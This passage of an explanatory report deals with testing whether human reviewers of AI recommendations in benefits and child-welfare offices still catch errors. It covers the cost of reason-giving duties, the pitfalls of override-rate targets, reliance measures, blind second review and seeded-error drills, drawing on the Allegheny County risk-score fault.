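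6. A quality officer outside the reviewer's line management reads the reasons without seeing the recommendation, and may correct the decision. Managers may not use a reviewer's override rate, or an honest mistake found this way, in an appraisal.

An office can estimate the cost of such a rule before adopting it. Colorado apparently didn't. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The estimates below assume that reviewers override 1,000 of 10,000 recommendations, and that each set of reasons takes ten minutes to write and three minutes for someone else to read.

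| Design | Sets of reasons | Writing | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, every override | 1,000 | 167 hours | 50 hours | 217 hours |
| Two-sided, every case | 10,000 | 1,667 hours | 500 hours | 2,167 hours |
| Two-sided, 5% sample (the clause above) | 500 | 83 hours | 25 hours | 108 hours |

Writing reasons in every case would probably take longer than making the decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians took a median of 106 seconds to decide each simulated case. At that speed, 10,000 decisions would take about 294 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to write the reasons. Benefits files may take longer to read, but writing reasons would still be a large share of the work.

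Which of the other two designs takes less time depends on the override rate. At 5%, they take the same time. At 2%, the one-sided duty would take only 43 hours, so an office with few overrides would spend more time on the sample but would learn something about its acceptances. If the office also wanted reasons for every decision to stop an existing payment, and there were 200 of those, this would add about 190 sets of reasons and 41 hours.

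The one-sided duty also takes less time if it discourages overrides. If reviewers made 600 overrides instead of 1,000, the total would fall from 217 hours to 130. The office would record a saving of 87 hours, even if most of the 400 missing overrides would have been right.

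## Testing whether human review still works

To find out whether reviewers still catch wrong recommendations, an office needs some cases where it knows the right answer independently of both the reviewer and the AI. The override rate doesn't measure this. Comparing rates over time and reading the reasons are easy ways to spot trouble, but the clearest evidence comes from showing reviewers recommendations known to be wrong. A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania once created such a test by accident when it gave staff wrong scores, and they made up for many of them.

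### Why a target override rate makes things worse

As earlier examples showed, careful and careless reviewers can have the same override rate. A single rate can also hide the fact that one group of cases gets no real review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers automated recruitment, describes a hiring manager who considers the scores and answers of successful candidates but rubber-stamps the rejection of those the software marked red. If the manager studies 20 promising applications, overrides six, and rejects the other 80 unread, the override rate is 6% overall but zero among those 80 applicants, who most needed a review.

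A minimum override rate meant to prevent rubber-stamping can force reviewers to introduce errors. Suppose reviewers must override at least 5% of 1,000 recommendations, but the AI gets only 10 wrong. They must make at least 50 overrides, and at least 40 of those will replace a right answer with a wrong one. A maximum rate can prevent reviewers from correcting errors. If the maximum is 5% and the AI gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, reviewers must leave at least 50 errors uncorrected.

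Staff can also feel bound by a limit on overrides that nobody has announced. Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An analytics team discussed the staff's override rate at monthly meetings. Staff didn't know what rate was acceptable but sensed that they had exceeded it in some months, and some said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment. They also had to write their reasons for overriding the highest scores, which they found tedious. Some had stopped sending feedback because the replies only explained why the score was right.

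A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. The rate becomes harmful when reviewers think their managers want a particular number.

### Comparing override rates before and after the duty begins

The easiest test uses only the decision log. An office compares override rates before and after it starts requiring reasons, adjusting for changes in the mix of cases, which can move the rate by several percentage points even if reviewers behave the same.

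Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, made a similar comparison for Allegheny County's risk score, introduced in August 2016. Their model controlled for the month, the type of allegation and the individual worker, since some workers investigate more readily than others. They also ran a placebo test comparing 2015 with the first seven months of 2016, before the county introduced the tool. Decisions were similar in both periods, so the shift that followed probably wasn't part of an existing trend.

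A staggered start makes the comparison more convincing. Suppose an agency has 12 offices and introduces the duty to give reasons in three more of them each quarter, in random order. In the first quarter, overrides fall from 8% to 5% in the three offices with the duty and from 8% to 7% in the other nine. Something else apparently lowered overrides by a percentage point everywhere, so the duty accounts for about two points. But if each office decides 500 cases a quarter, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from roughly zero to four points, so the agency should wait for the later groups before drawing a conclusion.

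Randomly assigning individual cases gives an even stronger comparison. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a child protection trial in which teams could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen subset of reported families. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21%. Yet when teams had the score, they investigated about as many families overall and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. A manager who tracked only agreement with the score might have concluded that it had no effect.

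Grimon and Mills avoided the selective-labels problem by measuring harm with hospital data, because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Their trial tested a risk score, but an agency could randomise a duty to explain overrides in the same way. Without a similar measure of harm, a fall in overrides would show only that the duty changed reviewers' behaviour, not whether they gave up their worst overrides or their best ones.

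### Reading a sample of reasons

Reading 200 sets of reasons at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. The reader should look for wording repeated across sets and, in each set, for facts that could only have come from that case's file.

An office can test whether reviewers' reasons contain facts specific to the case. It removes names and reference numbers from a reason, shows it to a colleague with five files, and asks which file it belongs to. Guessing would match about 10 of 50 reasons correctly, so if colleagues match only 12, the reviewers are writing reasons that would fit almost any case.

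When many reviewers give the same reason, the problem may lie with the AI or with the review. If 40 reviewers write that the system has misread the same kind of payslip, they have probably found a fault in the AI. It is more worrying if they all write "I agree with the assessment", because they may not have checked the cases.

Offices also need reasons for acceptances, or they will have no written explanation of the decisions most likely to involve deference. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO expects organisations to keep a log of overrides "including the reasons why". An office that did only this would make staff explain overrides but not acceptances. In the same guidance, the ICO also asks for a log of review decisions and the considerations behind them, which an office could reasonably apply to acceptances.

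Records of a discussion can show more than the reason written down at the end. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams wrote while deciding, and found signs that the score had drawn the teams' attention to facts it didn't include, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An office should sample reasons from across the range of scores, because reviewers who think for themselves about a score of 10 may still defer to a score of 20.

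Reading reasons can't show whether the decisions were right. A reviewer can cite page 6 accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Reviewers can accept wrong recommendations or reject right ones, so an office should measure how often each happens. To do this, it needs cases where the correct answer became known later, for example through an appeal, a biopsy or a corrected record.

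The simplest measures are over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept, and under-reliance, the share of right ones that they reject. Raees and Papangelis explain that these measures don't reveal whether the reviewer could tell good advice from bad or just happened to have the same opinion as the AI. Newer measures start with the answer the reviewer gave before seeing the recommendation, and use only the cases where either the reviewer or the AI was right, but not both:

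- *Relative self-reliance* is how often reviewers keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.
- *Relative AI reliance* is how often reviewers drop a wrong answer when the AI is right.

Suppose an office has 200 such records, and the results look like this (the figures are invented):

| Before the reviewer saw the recommendation | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right, AI right | 145 | 145 |
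| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 30 | 27 |
| Reviewer wrong, AI wrong | 5 | 0 |

The final decisions are right in 90% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the reviewers alone and 87.5% for the AI alone. But relative self-reliance is only 40%, because the reviewers gave up 12 of the 20 right answers that the AI disagreed with. Relative AI reliance is 90%. These reviewers do well because the AI is usually right, and if it got worse they would probably keep following it, as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did.

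Reviewers in this office accepted 17 wrong recommendations. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Twelve of the 17 cases fit this definition, because the reviewer started with the right answer. In the other five, the reviewer would have been wrong anyway, so the remedy is better training in the work itself.

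### What happened when a fault produced wrong scores

Allegheny County accidentally gave child-protection staff incorrect risk scores about real children, which no responsible agency would do deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the accident to test whether staff followed the scores despite the errors.

Call workers at the county's hotline decide whether to send an investigator to a family. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave most calls a score from 1 to 20. It used county records to predict whether each child would later be placed in care outside the home, and whether the child would be reported again. Workers saw the highest score that any child in the family received on either prediction. If a child scored 18 or more for placement, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Workers needed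 a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating such a call, but not to have a low-scoring call investigated.

The main fault was that some database queries returned zero when they should have returned another value, so the tool could miss parts of a family's history. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some were large. The researchers later recalculated the scores for decisions up to December 2017 and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

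Workers investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigators visited, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others. Workers were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

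The workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool's introduction. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated 71% after its introduction, up from 58% before, so they weren't simply ignoring the tool.

The workers could correct the scores because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family in the county's data system, which still held the correct records. Many had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. Kawakami and colleagues later saw staff making similar checks. One worker described a high score that seemed to be based mainly on a child's father, who the worker knew was in jail and had no contact with the child.

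The tool showed a score but not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing those facts might have helped workers find the fault. It might also have persuaded them to trust the summary and stop checking the original records.

The evidence that workers corrected scores is much stronger for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Fogliato and colleagues counted only 41 calls with a mistaken mandatory label in their later analysis, which used a slightly different sample. With so few calls, a rate of 57% has a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 71%, so the difference from 66% could be chance. They also found hints that workers deferred to the label. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a call with a mistaken label than a similar call without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services.

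This pattern matters for a duty to give reasons because only one kind of correction needed approval. Workers could investigate a call with a low score without approval, and they often did when the score was wrong. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call with a high placement score, and the evidence that they corrected those errors is weak. The need for approval may have deterred them, but they may also have been more afraid of leaving a child in danger than of making an unnecessary visit. No workers could drop high-scoring calls without approval, so the study can't separate these explanations.

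The fault also didn't affect families at random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Workers may have reacted to signs of danger without suspecting that the score was wrong. It would still be reasonable to call this effective review, since they used information the score had missed.

These results come from the tool's first 17 months, and the process has changed since. In the later interviews, staff believed they had become less likely to disagree with the tool. The county's human services department reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the software now preselects a decision for some high-risk and low-risk calls. The department says supervisors override these defaults "regularly", but that doesn't show whether they override the right ones.

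Other agencies can learn from their own errors if they keep a record of what reviewers saw at the time. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) used the calculation errors in about 10% of the Maryland worksheets mentioned earlier to test whether recommendations influenced sentences. They found no evidence of influence for property crimes, perhaps because judges had so much experience with these cases. Recommendations, including wrong ones, had more influence on sentences for rarer crimes with more complicated guidelines. An office should therefore test unusual cases separately, because good results on routine ones may not carry over.

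### Second reviewers who don't see the recommendation

Often no later event shows what the right decision was. In those cases, an office can ask a second reviewer to decide without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision.

Suppose a benefits office takes 400 claims where the AI recommended refusal and the caseworker accepted, and asks second reviewers to decide them without seeing the recommendation. It mixes in 100 claims with other results so that the reviewers can't assume every claim was refused. The second reviewers would have granted 60 of the 400. Not all 60 refusals were necessarily mistakes, because people disagree about difficult claims even without an AI. The office therefore gives those 60 to a third reviewer, who also doesn't see the recommendation and would grant 24.

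Two people working independently would have granted those 24 claims, which are 6% of the accepted refusals. If caseworkers override only 2% of recommended refusals, there are about three doubtful acceptances for every override. The office should examine the 24 files to see what the first caseworkers missed.

At 15 minutes a file, this takes 140 hours. Two reviewers can make the same mistake, particularly if they had the same training, so their agreement is good evidence but not proof. The second reviewers may also take more care than usual if they know they are part of a check. Putting these files in their normal queue would make the comparison fairer.

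### Planting known errors

An office can test reviewers directly by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. Hunter and colleagues call such an exercise a *reliance drill* and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. In their example, a doctor uses an AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a small but important medical error. The doctor passes the drill by rejecting that draft.

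The ICO suggests a similar exercise, which it calls "mystery shopping", to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. Neither source reports results. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, so for now drills are better supported as a way to measure over-reliance than as a way to reduce it.

The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the AI really makes. An office can take them from past recommendations it later corrected, and include both obvious and subtle ones. A reviewer who misses a claimant's date of death has a more serious problem than one who misses an unusual exemption.

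No real person should suffer because a reviewer fails the test. These safeguards would prevent most of the risk:

- The office uses invented claimants, or closed files with the identifying details changed.
- The software blocks any letter, payment or refusal from a seeded file, and the office checks that this works before the test starts.
- Someone outside the team keeps a list of the seeded files and removes them from the records afterwards, so that they don't distort statistics or train the next version of the AI.
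- Reviewers know that the office runs tests but not when. They can suspend a test in an emergency.
- The office tells reviewers about missed errors soon afterwards, and doesn't use the results in appraisals.

Changing recommendations in live cases would be more realistic, but it could delay help or cause harm if the block failed. Hunter and colleagues advise using a separate training environment where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons. A benefits office also has little reason to take the risk, since it can adapt an old file into a believable test case.

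This is usually the most expensive test. If each of 100 files takes an hour and a half to prepare and 15 minutes to review, the work takes 175 hours, and changing the software adds to the cost. The test also takes reviewers away from real claimants.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices use the same AI on similar claims, and each overrides 2% of the AI's recommendations. Both then run a test with 100 deliberately planted errors.

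| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate on real cases | 2% | 2% |
| Seeded errors caught | 70 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Rough 95% interval for the catch rate | 60% to 78% | 4% to 15% |

The intervals show how much luck could have affected the results, and they are too far apart for luck to explain the difference. They are calculated as if each catch or miss were independent of the others. If only five reviewers took part in each office, one very careless reviewer could account for many of the misses, and the true uncertainty would be greater. A smaller test would also be less precise. Catching 14 of 20 seeded errors is again 70%, but the interval would run from 48% to 85%.

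The north office can reasonably say that its reviewers catch most errors of the kinds it tested, and it has no urgent need to change its rule on giving reasons. But because 30 errors got through, it should keep its other safeguards and find out what those errors had in common.

The south office can't count on its reviewers as a safeguard. It should report the result to whoever is responsible for the system and, until the catch rate improves, have someone else check recommended refusals before they take effect. Heavy workloads or poor training could produce the same figure, so the result doesn't show that the duty to give reasons is to blame. To test whether it is, the office could make reasons optional for a random half of its reviewers, as suggested for the Home Office, and test both halves again.

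The catch rates also help explain the identical override rates. Each office makes 200 overrides in 10,000 cases. If all of the north office's overrides are correct and its reviewers catch 70% of real errors, as with the seeded ones, the AI must have made about 286 errors, of which 86 got through. The AI should have made about as many errors in the south office's cases, but reviewers there would catch only 23 of them. Their other 177 overrides would then have replaced correct recommendations with wrong ones. These figures assume that real errors are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones, but they show that two offices with the same override rate can differ greatly in the quality of their review.

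In a seeded test, the office must also count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors. Here the 2% override rate rules out indiscriminate rejection.

Both offices might pass a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of checklist questions, such as whether reviewers have received training, know that they tend to trust AI too much, and have a stop button. They say that testing whether reviewers actually detect wrong outputs gives better evidence but takes time and expertise. They suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist result is unclear. But the south office's checklist could look clear, so a small seeded test after every major change to the AI or the staff would be safer.

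### When reviewers recognise the test, or nobody agrees on the answer

Reviewers may recognize a seeded file because the claimant has no earlier letters or because a colleague has told them about it. Their catch rate will then be higher than it would be in their ordinary work. An office can check for this by showing reviewers a mixture of seeded and real files afterwards and asking them to pick out the seeded ones. If they do no better than chance, recognition probably wasn't a serious problem.

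Reviewers who know that the office runs tests may read every file more carefully, even if they can't recognise individual tests. This helps if the tests continue, but a catch rate measured during a single week of testing may not last. Hunter and colleagues also warn that reviewers might become too suspicious of good advice, or avoid the tests by using AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

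Many decisions have no agreed right answer, which makes human review harder to test. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that researchers have mostly studied over-reliance where they could check answers, as in medicine or programming. Ethical judgments and personal advice can't be checked in the same way, and a language model's answer can be partly right. Langer and colleagues raise the same difficulty about fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

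A researcher could test judges by planting a wrong criminal record or an arithmetic error in an AI's sentencing recommendations, because everyone would agree that these were mistakes. The researcher couldn't plant a sentence that was wrong by exactly six months, because people don't agree that precisely on the correct sentence. A judge who caught every arithmetic error might therefore still defer to a recommended range that was too harsh.

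An office can still measure how much a recommendation influences such decisions by hiding it from some reviewers, as in the experiment proposed earlier for anchoring. Suppose six in ten reviewers grant a difficult claim without seeing a recommendation, but only one in ten grant it after seeing a recommendation to refuse. If this pattern holds across many files, the recommendations are changing decisions. This doesn't show which group is right, but the office can ask reviewers who refused after seeing the recommendation what in the file persuaded them.
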